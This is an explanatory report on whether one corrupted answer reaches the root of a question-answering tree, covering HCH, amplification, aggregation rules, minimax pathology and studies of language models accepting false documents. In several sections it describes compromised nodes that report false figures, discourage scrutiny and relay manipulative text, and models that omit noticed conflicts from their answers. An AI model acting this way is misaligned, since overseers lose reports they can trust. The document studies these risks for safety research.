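# Whether a single corrupted answer propagates to the root of a question-answering tree

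## What is a question-answering tree, and what can go wrong at one node?

A question-answering tree is a way of answering a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. Each *node* is one person, or one copy of an AI model, working on one question. A node can think of a few smaller questions whose answers would help, give each one to another node, and use the replies to write its own answer. Those nodes may do the same with the questions they receive. The *root* at the top gives the final answer, and the *leaves* at the bottom answer without asking anything further. A *parent* is a node that asks a subquestion, a *child* is the node that answers it, and most nodes in the middle of a tree are both.

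AI safety researchers took up such trees because training a model on a task requires someone to judge how well it did, and some tasks are too large for one person to do, or to understand well enough to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person can still judge a small piece of such a task. If the pieces add up, people who can only check small pieces could supervise a system that does the whole task.

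But the large answer then depends on many small ones, and nobody looks at all of them. One of them may be false, or a node may have stopped trying to answer its question.

### A bridge with three parts

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that the authorities have closed an old road bridge and the root has to say whether it can reopen. A bridge is only as strong as its weakest part, which here must carry 37.5 tonnes, so the root asks three children how much the girders, the deck and the piers can bear. The answers are 44, 40 and 60 tonnes. The smallest, 40, is more than 37.5, so the root answers "reopen".

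Each child may have had children of its own. The girder node could have asked one node for the grade of the steel and another for how much metal has been lost to rust, and then worked out a strength from the two answers. The root receives only the result, "44 t".

Now suppose that the girders can really bear only 32 t.

| | What the root hears | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Girders | 44 t | 32 t |
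| Deck | 40 t | 40 t |
| Piers | 60 t | 60 t |
| Weakest part | 40 t (deck) | 32 t (girders) |
| Answer | reopen | keep closed |

One false number out of three reverses the root's answer. The root ends up relying on the deck's 40 t, which is true, so a justification of its answer would cite that figure. The false number caused the error by taking the girders out of consideration, and any figure of 37.5 t or above would have done the same.

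*Aggregation* is the rule or judgement by which a parent turns its children's answers into its own. Here the rule is "take the smallest number and compare it with 37.5". The rule affects whether a wrong answer from one child changes the parent's answer. If the deck had been able to carry only 30 t, the root's answer would have been to keep the bridge closed, whatever the answer about the girders.

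### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano calls the idealised version of such a tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a woman has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine to help her. Consulting it amounts to consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it is meant to define what a careful person would conclude about a question if she had as much help as she wanted, all of it from people who think as she does. Whether such a crowd, with perhaps an hour each, could work out something that takes one person years of study is an open question.

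The definition looks circular, and for some ways of using the machine it is. Suppose the woman types in every question she receives and repeats the machine's answer. Then "reopen" fits the definition, because she and the machine both give that answer, but "keep closed" fits equally well. The definition picks out a single answer only if the questions get smaller on the way down, so that every branch eventually reaches a question she can answer unaided. This suggests that a tree made entirely of sensible people can still settle on an answer for no good reason.

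HCH comes in two versions. In the simpler one, usually called weak HCH, a parent asks a child one question, receives an answer, and cannot contact that child again. In strong HCH, the parent can ask the same child follow-up questions. Messages can also include pointers to other nodes, which let one node put another in touch with a third. Christiano came to use "HCH" alone for the strong version, which can cause confusion when comparing older and newer discussions.

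The difference greatly affects how errors spread. In a plain tree, the only route from a node to the root is through its parent, its parent's parent and so on. If the node that measures rust on the girders goes wrong, its error can reach the root only through the girder node's answer, "44 t". With pointers, the girder node might pass the rust node's address to the root, which might give it to the deck node, since decks rust too. The faulty rust node then affects two branches, and the root may mistake their agreement for confirmation. But the longer exchanges also let the root ask where the 44 came from, which it can't do in a plain tree.

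### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody has unlimited copies of a careful person, so the practical proposal is to approximate the tree with a trained model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. M is then trained to imitate Amp(M), and the process repeats with the improved model. Answering with the help of copies of the model is called *amplification*, and training a new model to give the same result in one step is called *distillation*.

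In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, a human expert H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion, which the current model X answers. H reads the answer and thinks of another subquestion, repeating this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. To save human time, a second model learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and takes over H's role in producing training data. X then learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers. At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H, but H can answer some easy questions alone. X learns to answer those, and its help then lets H answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an "exponentially large team" of copies of H.

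Each round of training uses a single level of splitting, so the levels of the tree are spread over the course of training, and the finished model answers directly without a tree. A false answer about girders can therefore affect more than one branch. It can enter the training data, and the model may then repeat it to every later parent with a similar question. H also chooses each subquestion after reading the previous answer, so a false first answer can lead H to ask the wrong second question, and even an honest answer to that question is of little use.

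There is a little evidence about how such a loop copes with bad answers. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. The subanswers were noise at the start, so better answers can replace errors made early in training. That is mildly encouraging about honest mistakes, but it is no evidence about manipulation, because a fixed program cannot be persuaded and random noise is not designed to mislead. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. On OpenAI's website, Christiano and Amodei presented the method as a way for humans to supervise indirectly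 what they cannot perform or judge themselves, and described the work so far as preliminary.

*An overview of 11 proposals* adds a safeguard to the training loop by having Amp(M), the human with the model's help, periodically oversee M as training changes it. Because this overseer relies on the model it is examining, how useful the safeguard is depends on the kind of failure it has to find.

### Two ways to get to 44

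The false figure for the girders could have come about in quite different ways.

In one story, the girder node looks up the original drawings, gives the strength of the steel when it was new, and overlooks a later survey that reports heavy rust. This is a *wrong answer*, meaning one that is false but given in good faith. Misunderstandings also count, as when the node takes "how strong are the girders?" to mean "how strong were they built to be?" and answers that question correctly.

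In the other story, the girder node opens the inspection file and finds a long, strangely convincing text. By the end, the node believes that the bridge must open no matter what, and that its duty is to report 44 t and discourage further questions. It is now a *compromised node*, meaning that it has stopped working honestly on its question. Somebody may have planted the text, but a node can also be compromised without an attacker. In a big enough tree, a chain of odd questions may lead some node to an argument that happens to compromise whoever reads it.

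The root can't tell an honest mistake from a compromised node by the answer alone, since it receives only "44 t" in both cases. If the root asks how the node got the figure, an honest node will mention the drawings and their date, and the mistake has a good chance of being discovered. A compromised node will give a reassuring story. If messages can be longer than a number, it may send its parent the same text that compromised it, and it may also ask its own children manipulative questions. A compromised node might therefore change what the root is trying to do, as well as mislead it about girders.

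The line between them is not perfectly sharp. A node that accepts a bad argument about steel, and sincerely believes the 44 t figure, has in some sense been talked round as well. The useful test is probably whether the node is still trying to answer its question. If it is, better evidence should correct it. *Corrupted answer* covers both cases.

### A million chances to fail

The bridge needed four nodes, or a dozen if the children ask questions of their own. The trees that people have in mind for really hard questions are far larger. Let b be the number of subquestions that each node asks and d the number of levels below the root. The number of nodes is then

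N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

With b = 10 and d = 6 this comes to 1,111,111.

Let ε be the chance that a given node produces a corrupted answer on its own, that is, without any other node having misled it. Take ε to be one in a million, which would be an extraordinary record for a person or for a model. If the nodes fail independently of each other, the chance that the whole tree contains at least one corrupted answer is

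1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nε) = 1 − e^(−1.11) ≈ 0.67.

So there is about a 67% chance that something has gone wrong somewhere, although each node is right 999,999 times in a million.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because the nodes are copies of one person or one model and have the same blind spots. At the opposite extreme, the copies all fail together or not at all, so the chance of any failure is only one in a million, but a failure corrupts every answer. The average number of corrupted answers is 1.11 in both cases. It also matters whether ε is spread evenly across questions. A node might fail once in a million times on any question, or every time on one question in a million. Asking again helps in the first case but not in the second, and a hostile author who knows which question causes the failure will make sure it comes up.

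The cautious assumption is that any single failure, anywhere in the tree, makes the root's answer wrong. The 67% chance of at least one failure is then also the chance that the root is wrong, and the only remedy is to make ε well below 1/N, since at exactly 1/N the chance of a failure is still 63%. For the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, an ε of one in a hundred million brings the chance down to about 1.1%. Showing by testing that a node is that reliable would take something like 300 million questions in a row without a failure. Each further level requires ε to be ten times smaller. A tree with ten levels below the root has more than 11 billion nodes, and at one failure in a million it would contain about 11,000 corrupted answers.

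If the cautious assumption is right, large trees look close to hopeless. The assumption is plausible for compromised nodes, because if a message can compromise the parent that reads it, and that parent's message can compromise the next, the correct work of a million other nodes makes no difference. For wrong answers, the assumption seems too strong. Nine in ten nodes of the large tree are leaves, six levels below the root, so a typical false answer has to get past six parents in a row, and each of them might notice the error or not need the answer.

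## When does one wrong sub-answer change the parent's answer?

A parent that does not notice that an answer is false may still answer correctly, because it did not need that answer. Suppose for now that parents accept every answer they receive. Let m be the probability that a corrupted answer changes the parent's answer once the parent has accepted it. If the parent's answer stays the same, the error is *masked*.

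Suppose the pier node returns 90 t instead of the true 60 t, while the girder node correctly returns 32 t. The smallest figure is still 32 t, so the root rightly keeps the bridge closed despite the 30 t error. The girder node's false answer of 44 t was only 12 t too high, but it reopened the bridge because the girders were the weakest part. So m depends on the other children's answers as well as on the false one.

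Whether a wrong sub-answer changes the parent's answer also depends on how much detail the parent has to report, because a yes or no can stay the same when a number would change. If the deck node gives 20 t instead of 40 t, the root still answers "keep closed". If the root question were about the bridge's strength in tonnes, the answer would drop from 32 to 20.

### Five rules for combining answers

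Suppose a parent has three children that answer different yes/no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" with probability r, independently of the others. One child answers incorrectly. This changes the parent's answer only if the other two children's answers don't already determine it, and m is the probability that they don't. The last two rows of the table are for children that report numbers.

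| Rule | When one wrong answer matters | m with three children |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | the other two are "yes" | r², which is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.81 at r = 0.9 |
| Any one suffices | the other two are "no" | (1 − r)², which is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.01 at r = 0.9 |
| Threshold (at least two of three) | the other two disagree | 2r(1 − r), which is 0.50 at r = 0.5 and 0.18 at r = 0.9 |
| Weakest link (report the smallest number) | it changes the smallest number | 1/3 for a figure that is too high, 1 for one that is far too low |
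| Average | always, but by only a third of the error | 1 |

The yes/no rules are all cases of "at least k of b", for which

m = C(b − 1, k − 1) · r^(k−1) · (1 − r)^(b−k),

where C(b − 1, k − 1) counts the ways of choosing k − 1 of the other b − 1 children. Setting k = b gives "all must hold", and k = 1 gives "any one suffices".

Under "any one suffices", a wrong sub-answer rarely changes the parent's answer at r = 0.9, because the other two children nearly always supply a "yes". But people often use that rule to look for something rare, such as a bug in any part of a program. If each part has a 1% chance of containing a bug, m is 0.99², or 98%, so one false alarm or overlooked bug nearly always changes the parent's answer. "All must hold" is instead most vulnerable when r is high. Every step of a valid proof holds, so r is 1, and wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting the whole proof.

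Under the weakest-link rule, the direction of the error matters. Overstating a child's number changes the parent's answer only if that child's true number was the smallest, which is a one-in-three chance if all three children are equally likely to be the weakest. A large enough understatement always changes the parent's answer. But once the root compares the smallest number with 37.5, the rule becomes "all must hold", because the bridge may reopen only if every part can carry 37.5 t.

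Averaging dilutes errors. The girder node's 12 t would move an average of three figures by 4 t, and after six levels of averaging in threes it would come to about 16 kg. That may sound like a reason to average wherever possible. But the average of the three true strengths is 44 t, so a root that averaged them would reopen the bridge without any child having made a mistake. The question largely dictates the rule, and a designer can't simply choose the one with the smallest m. (A vote among several nodes that all answer the same question is a different device, because it adds answers that the parent did not otherwise need.)

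A masked error can also cause a wrong answer later. Suppose the piers can bear only 30 t but the pier node reports 90 t, while the girders are still at 32 t. The root correctly keeps the bridge closed. Engineers then strengthen the girders to 50 t and ask again, and the tree reuses its old figure for the piers to save work. The deck, at 40 t, now appears to be the weakest part, so the root wrongly answers "reopen".

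### Following an error through several levels

If each parent passes on an error with the same probability m, independently of the others, an error d levels below the root reaches it with probability m^d. With m = 0.5 and d = 6, that probability is 1 in 64.

This is the comfortable case, and it fails when the same circumstance makes every parent sensitive. Suppose that every node uses "all must hold" and that every claim at the leaves is in fact true. Nothing can then mask a false "no", so m is 1 all the way up. If each leaf is wrong with probability p, independently of the rest, a parent of b leaves is right only when all of them are right, and its own chance of being wrong is

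p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^b.

The same step applies at the next level, with p′ in place of p. The result is very different if every second level uses "any one suffices". A node with that rule is wrong here only if all its children are wrong, which has probability p^b. With three children per node and leaves that are wrong 1% of the time, the two trees compare as follows.

| Levels above the leaves | "All" at every level | "All" and "any" in turn |
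|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.0026% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 0.0079% |
| 4 | 55.7% | about 5 in 10 trillion |
| 6 | 99.9% | practically zero |

The right-hand column shows a favorable case. Every leaf claim is true, so each "any" node has three sound answers and can lose two of them without giving a wrong answer. If only one of the three options is sound, a false "no" about that option can be enough to make the node's answer wrong, and the level offers much less protection.

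Errors also have to be fairly rare at the leaves to die out. If 30% of the leaves are wrong, six alternating levels reduce the error rate to 20%, and further levels reduce it more. If 35% are wrong, six levels raise the rate to 57%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. The threshold is about 31.8%, which solves p = (1 − (1 − p)³)³. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tabulates this threshold for up to 50 children per node. It falls as the nodes get wider, to 16.5% with ten children.

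The effect of errors also depends on whether someone chooses where they go. In the tree with four alternating levels and 81 leaves, nine false answers are enough to reverse the root. Any one of the root's three children is enough to support it, so all three must be wrong, but each of them needs only one wrong child of its own, and the pattern repeats below. Nine errors placed at random would reverse the root about five times in 10 trillion, while someone who knows the tree and can choose the leaves could do it every time.

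### Why looking further ahead can make a decision worse

Nau, a computer scientist, was interested in that dividing line because two-player games have the same alternating structure. A player can force a win if *any* move leads to a position where *all* of the opponent's replies lose. A chess program can't follow most games to the end, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each position there is. It then works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. This procedure, called minimax, amounts to evaluating a tree of answers with estimates at the leaves.

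*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) reported an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes the decision more and more random. Chess programs play better when they search deeper, and for a long time nearly everyone assumed that this was true of game trees in general.

His 1982 paper found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose, the study of how efficient search methods are. Each square of a board carries a random mark, which makes it a win for one player or the other. The players take turns to cut the board in half and throw one half away, one of them always cutting vertically and the other horizontally, and the last remaining square decides the winner. To estimate a position, the program counts the squares in its favour. Nau calculated how often it would pick the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With fifteen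 moves left in the game, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time. One that looked thirteen moves ahead did so 50.1% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. (Looking fourteen moves ahead brings the program so close to the end that it always chooses correctly.)

Minimax returned a worse decision despite working from better estimates, so poor estimates deep in the tree were not the cause. Counting squares becomes much more accurate as the game nears its end. With three moves left, it picks the winning move 94.7% of the time using a single move of lookahead.

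The trouble comes from how minimax combines rough estimates. A node that takes the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high, and the node above it, which takes the lowest, tends to pick one that is too low. Each node also discards every estimate except the one it picks. With enough branches, nearly every node that takes the highest value has a child with a very high one, so the values become more alike toward the root. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proves a version of this for trees where every position has a large enough chance of receiving the top score, and where the scores of other positions at the same depth have only a limited effect on that chance. As the search deepens, it becomes almost certain that all the available moves will end up with the same value, and the program has to choose among them at random. The chance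 is large enough if it is above the same threshold as before, which is why wide trees are more at risk.

According to Nau, Pearl found that for one class of games, the error of the estimates has to shrink by more than half with each further level, or searching deeper will do harm. The error in a question-answering tree is unlikely to shrink that quickly if each further level only makes the questions slightly easier.

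Yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. One difference from Pearl's game is that a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions, whereas in Pearl's game the strengths of neighbouring positions are unrelated. Nau built a second game with the same moves, in which the strength of a position changes a little at each step. He simulated 3,200 games of each kind, with five choices at every move and seven moves left. As the program's lookahead increased from one move to five, its share of correct choices fell from 59.4% to 53.8% in Pearl's game and rose from 96.9% to 99.8% in Nau's.

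Another difference is that chess games can end early. Pearl found that the harm disappears if some branches stop at random depths, where the program can use the exact result instead of an estimate. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, also supports the suspicion that the harm arises in games whose wins all lie at the same depth. Part of the paradox may have come from the early mathematical models, since *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes a model with real-valued positions in which a suitable description of the estimator's errors is enough to remove the paradox. It is not purely an artefact, though, because Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations in which looking ahead does harm in two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle.

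A question-answering tree looks more like Pearl's game if one node picks the best of several unrelated plans and the nodes below it pick the most serious of several objections to each plan. Adding levels to such a tree could make its choice worse, even if every answer is given in good faith and the leaves become more accurate. A tree that splits "can the bridge reopen?" into questions about the girders, deck and piers does not look much like Pearl's game.

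One remedy is to pass more than a single winning value up the tree. Pearl suggested treating each estimate as the probability that a position is a forced win, and multiplying the probabilities on the way up so that every child affects the result. Nau tried this on Pearl's game with thirteen moves left. As the lookahead went from one move to eleven, minimax's share of correct choices fell from 61.6% to 52.1%, while the new method's rose from 62.0% to 67.7%. In the game where strength changes gradually, the two did about equally well. Nau was a little disappointed that the new method never won more than 55% of the games when the two played each other at Pearl's game. One better decision is often not enough to win, because the player has to keep making them.

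### Leaves as witnesses to the root

Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, analyze how many false leaves a tree can tolerate when its nodes pass up degrees of belief. In their model, the truth starts at the root as a hidden sign, plus or minus. Each child, down to the leaves, copies its parent's sign with probability (1 + θ)/2 and otherwise takes the opposite one. A child's sign is independent of its parent's when θ = 0 and always matches it when θ = 1. An observer sees only the leaves and has to infer the root's sign.

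If each node has b children and bθ² is greater than 1, the leaves carry some information about the root, however deep the tree is. Mathematicians call bθ² = 1 the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For example, if each node has ten children and θ is 0.5, meaning that a child agrees with its parent three times in four, then bθ² is 2.5 and the leaves still carry some information about the root.

The observer uses *belief propagation*, which computes the odds for each node from the odds of its children, level by level. In the example, a leaf with a plus multiplies the odds that its parent is a plus by 3, and a leaf with a minus divides them by 3. Masking occurs here too, but as a matter of degree. Nine pluses and one minus give odds of 6,561 to 1. If somebody flips one of the pluses, the odds drop to 729 to 1, and the parent is still nearly certain to be a plus. If the leaves are split five to five, the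 odds are even, and one flip makes them 9 to 1.

How many flipped leaves the observer can tolerate depends on how they are chosen. Earlier work showed that if each leaf flips independently at random, with a probability below one half that doesn't change with the tree's depth, the observer can still work out the root's odds accurately in very deep trees.

An adversary who sees all the leaves and can flip any of them is far more dangerous. He wants to turn the leaves of a "plus" tree into leaves that could just as well have come from a "minus" tree. In the example, a plus parent has on average 75% plus children and a minus parent has 25%, so he needs to change only half of the root's children and can leave everything below the other half as it is. Below each child he changes, he again needs to change only half, and so on down. He therefore has to flip about θ^d of the leaves, which is 1 in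 64 after six levels and about one in a million after twenty. Hopkins and Li prove that against such an adversary, no method of inference does noticeably better than guessing in a deep tree.

Hopkins and Li also study a "semirandom" adversary, which falls between these two cases. Each leaf is made available to the adversary at random with probability ρ. He then looks at the whole tree and flips whichever available leaves he wants. Belief propagation still works if bθ² is above the threshold by a factor that grows with the logarithm of b, and if ρ is below some constant times θ. It doesn't need to know which leaves were available to him. The limit on ρ is close to the best possible, because no method can infer the root once ρ is well above θ. In their proof, the most that the adversary can shift a node's belief shrinks on average by at least half from each level to the next, because a child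 with a distorted belief is only one of many and the adversary can't choose where to concentrate his flips. The same holds if he can choose the leaves but can flip only a limited number in each small part of the tree. Hopkins and Li leave open whether inference remains possible all the way down to bθ² = 1.

How much of this carries over to a tree of answers is debatable. In the model, every leaf carries evidence about the same fact, so millions of correct leaves can outweigh the corrupted ones. In a question-answering tree, only one node may look up the grade of the steel, and the answers about the deck and the piers are no evidence about it. The model fits better where a parent combines several kinds of evidence for a single claim, such as using a load test, an inspection and the record of past repairs to judge whether the girders are sound. The model also makes corruption easier to overcome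 by assuming that only leaves go wrong and that every node above them calculates flawlessly, using the exact reliability of the copying.

A tree can still give the right answer after many random errors, yet give a wrong one after a few deliberately placed errors. This difference probably carries over, since it also appeared in the tree of 81 leaves under quite different rules. A low average m is therefore reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about an opponent who can pick the question.

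### When the rule is a reader's judgement

A girder node built on a language model would probably send the root a few paragraphs about steel, rust and an old survey, with "44 t" somewhere in the middle. The root reads them along with the text it has received about the deck and the piers, then produces its answer. No formula gives m for a root that works this way. The root might discount the 44 t because the text is hedged, or give it too much weight because the text is detailed. It might also ignore all three sub-answers and rely on its prior assumptions about old bridges, in which case m is close to zero and asking the sub-questions added little.

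An experimenter can measure m by giving the same parent the same question and set of answers many times, changing only one answer, which is true in half the runs and false in the other half. The comparison is necessary because a model may answer differently from one run to the next even when its input is the same. If the root answers "reopen" in 10% of the runs with the true girder figure and in 45% of the runs with the false one, the false figure accounts for 35 percentage points, and the other 10 come from the root's ordinary variation between runs.

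The value of m depends on whether the experimenter inserts a misplaced digit, an out-of-date strength from a real drawing, or a passage written to persuade. The figure for a misplaced digit is a poor guide to the figure for a persuasive passage, and a more persuasive passage than any yet tried could give a higher one. m may also be higher near the root than near the leaves, because a parent that passes on a false claim rewords it, perhaps dropping the original hedges.

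A small uncertainty in m becomes a large uncertainty in how often an error reaches the root. Even if the parent always gives the same answer to the same inputs, 200 test questions would estimate an m of 30% only to within about six percentage points either way. An error six levels down would reach the root about once in 5,200 times if the true value is 24%, and about once in 460 if it is 36%.

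## When does a parent notice that a sub-answer is wrong?

So far, this report has assumed that parents accept every answer their children return. A real parent would question some of them. If the girder node returned 440 t, the root would suspect a misplaced decimal point, because an old road bridge carries far less than that. But 44 t, the wrong answer that reopens the bridge, is plausible, so the root would have no similar reason to question it.

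A *sanity check* is any test that a parent applies to a child's answer before using it. Let c be the chance that the check catches a corrupted answer. An uncaught error changes the parent's answer with probability m. For a given parent, c varies with the error. The same root might have a c close to 1 for "440 t" and close to 0 for "44 t".

### Does it look like an answer?

The simplest check tests only the form of the answer. At the root, a few lines of code could require a single number in tonnes between 5 and 200, without anyone reading the answer. This would reject 440 t, an empty reply and "44 metres", but it would accept 44 t and every other false figure in the range.

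The form of an answer can also reveal an error, because wrong answers often look odd. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used this to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to a language model chose each move, given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded any reply that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and asked again. It also collected several replies for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It finished the puzzle without an error.

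Length was a useful warning sign, since replies over about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten and short ones about one time in a thousand. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it helped more on particular moves that the model kept getting wrong. If errors had been independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the system allowed long replies and a helper program repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds of reply reduced the number. A parent that repairs a garbled answer therefore loses evidence that the answer may be wrong.

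A long reply is probably a less reliable sign of error for girders than for the puzzle. Every move in the puzzle is simple, so a long reply means that something has gone wrong, but a long reply about rust may only mean that rust is complicated. Anyone who wants to plant a false figure for a girder's strength will also take care to write it neatly.

### Does it fit what the parent already believes?

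The root may have a rough idea of what old road bridges can carry, say 20 to 60 t. Comparing the answer with this range takes almost no extra work, since the root has to read the answer anyway. Again, 440 t fails and 44 t passes. *Task Matters* (2025) divides plausibility into agreement with common knowledge and consistency with basic logic, and 44 t meets both criteria. The check also rejects surprising but true answers, which are often the ones most worth asking for.

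*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) provides some evidence on how well language models notice that an answer they are given is wrong. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about things like drug doses, Olympic records and place names. Each model answered each question on its own, and then again with a document in which the answer had been altered. On questions they had first answered correctly, GPT-4o switched to the document's false answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six, 31% of the time. The further the false answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg, GPT-4o repeated a document's false answer of 45 mg but not one of 300 mg.

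These rates may overstate how readily the models accepted false text. The prompt told them to use the supplied text, and they followed the text less when a different prompt invited them to use their own judgement. Deferring to the text was also reasonable, because GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without a document and 94% with an accurate one.

The test is too easy in one respect to represent a question-answering tree, though, because the 61% covers only questions the model could already answer. Models were more likely to follow the document when they were less sure of their own answer, and a parent that has delegated a question is presumably not very sure of the answer.

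Wu and colleagues also tried using the document's answer only when the model was more confident in it than in its own unaided answer. They adjusted the comparison because models are nearly always confident when they have a document. With GPT-4o, this reduced errors from following false documents by about two-thirds, but quadrupled, from a low level, the errors from ignoring accurate ones.

Newer models still have this problem. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five could answer reliably, chose the most believable wrong option for each, and had a model write a document supporting it. In a multiple-choice test, the five models together followed the document in more than half of their answers. The models mostly resisted the false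 claims only in an older set of questions, where those claims were blatant. Across all the sets, the models mentioned in about a third of their responses that the document conflicted with what they knew.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks that relied on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter of the most plausible. They flagged conflicts about as often in low-stakes tasks as in high-stakes ones, so the root may be no more careful when lives depend on the bridge. But the models weren't told to look for errors, and a parent told to do so might do better.

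Models that mentioned a conflict mostly kept their own, correct answer. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer that the user sees. A girder node that did this would pass up only "44 t", so the root would get no sign of the conflict.

An explanation gives the parent more to check, but it can also make a false answer more convincing, so it is unclear whether parents should ask for explanations along with the answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

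### Asking around

The root can also compare its children's answers with each other. This takes only some reading, but the children answer different questions, so there is often nothing to compare. For example, strengths of 44, 40 and 60 t for the girders, deck and piers are compatible, and so are 32, 40 and 60 t. A contradiction might appear by chance, such as when the girder answer mentions steel from 1931 and the deck answer mentions that engineers replaced all the steel in 1958. This would show that one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

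The root could create an overlap on purpose by giving two nodes questions that depend on the same fact, though this takes extra work. This check would still miss any mistake both nodes make, such as when both quote the same outdated drawing.

Seeing several texts together can make a model less likely to accept true statements as well as false ones. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o followed the false document in 38% of cases instead of 58%. But when Claude Opus's own answer was wrong and the document was right, it used the document in 78% of cases instead of 90%.

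The root could reveal an honest mistake by asking the girder node a follow-up question about the date of its source. This takes another exchange, and the reply may also be wrong. Weak HCH doesn't allow follow-ups, so the root has to brief a new node from scratch.

Follow-up questions miss whatever the parent doesn't ask about. A root without the information that rust weakens steel bridges has no reason to ask for the date. The way the parent asks may also matter. Luo and colleagues saw cases where a model rated a false document as fully plausible when asked directly, but objected when given a task that relied on the document. A root might therefore learn more by telling the girder node to plan a crossing for a 40 t lorry than by asking whether it is sure about the 44 t figure.

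### Doing some of the work again

The most thorough check is to work out the answer again. If the root repeats every step, the check takes as much work as the original branch, and there was no point in delegating. If the child took ten equally long steps and the root repeats one at random, the check takes a tenth of the work and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a single faulty step. Even repeating the faulty step can miss the mistake, because a root that starts from the same old drawings will also calculate 44 t.

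Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured c in a similar setting in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models solve problems with known answers, then had each model reason about each solution before accepting or rejecting it. How often a model caught a mistake depended heavily on which model had made it. On the same set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones are more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so their wrong solutions read like good ones.

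This is discouraging for trees whose nodes are all copies of one model. The child is as capable as the parent, so it is unlikely to make mistakes that the parent can easily detect.

The models often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject right answers. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections they examined on hard problems. Using a more capable checker didn't help much on these problems. On hard maths problems, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

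All of these checks are limited because a parent delegates questions it can't answer itself. If the root had enough information about girders to detect that 44 t was wrong, it probably wouldn't have needed to delegate the question.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,337 takes a while, but anyone can check 47 × 71. Similarly, if a child reports that page 212 contains a survey of the rust, the parent can check that page. A parent can safely delegate questions like these even if it doesn't know how to answer them.

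If the child reports that the file contains no later survey, the parent has no specific page to check and can only confirm the answer by reading the whole file. The girder node made this kind of mistake when it overlooked a survey. Its answer of 44 t also implies that no weak spot would give way under a smaller load. A node can support the answer that the girders are too weak by citing the rusted part, but it has no comparable evidence to cite when it answers that they are strong enough. Parents are probably better at checking reports of problems than reports that all is well, which is a drawback for anyone using a tree to find out whether something is safe.

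*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that are easy to detect, because they clash with arithmetic, a formal specification or the evidence they cite, from those that take as much expertise to detect as it would take to answer correctly. It also allows for a blind spot, meaning errors that none of the checkers can detect. If 30% of errors fall in the blind spot, c can't rise above 70%, however many checkers there are. That ceiling could be low if the checkers are copies of one model.

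### What a check is worth

Suppose 2,000 answers reach their parents and 5% of them are wrong. The parents also wrongly reject 5% of the right answers. In the first column of figures, c is 80%. In the second, an adversary has made the errors more plausible, which lowers c to 20%.

| | c = 80% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Right answers rejected | 95 | 95 |
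| Right answers accepted | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Share of rejected answers that were right | 54% | 83% |

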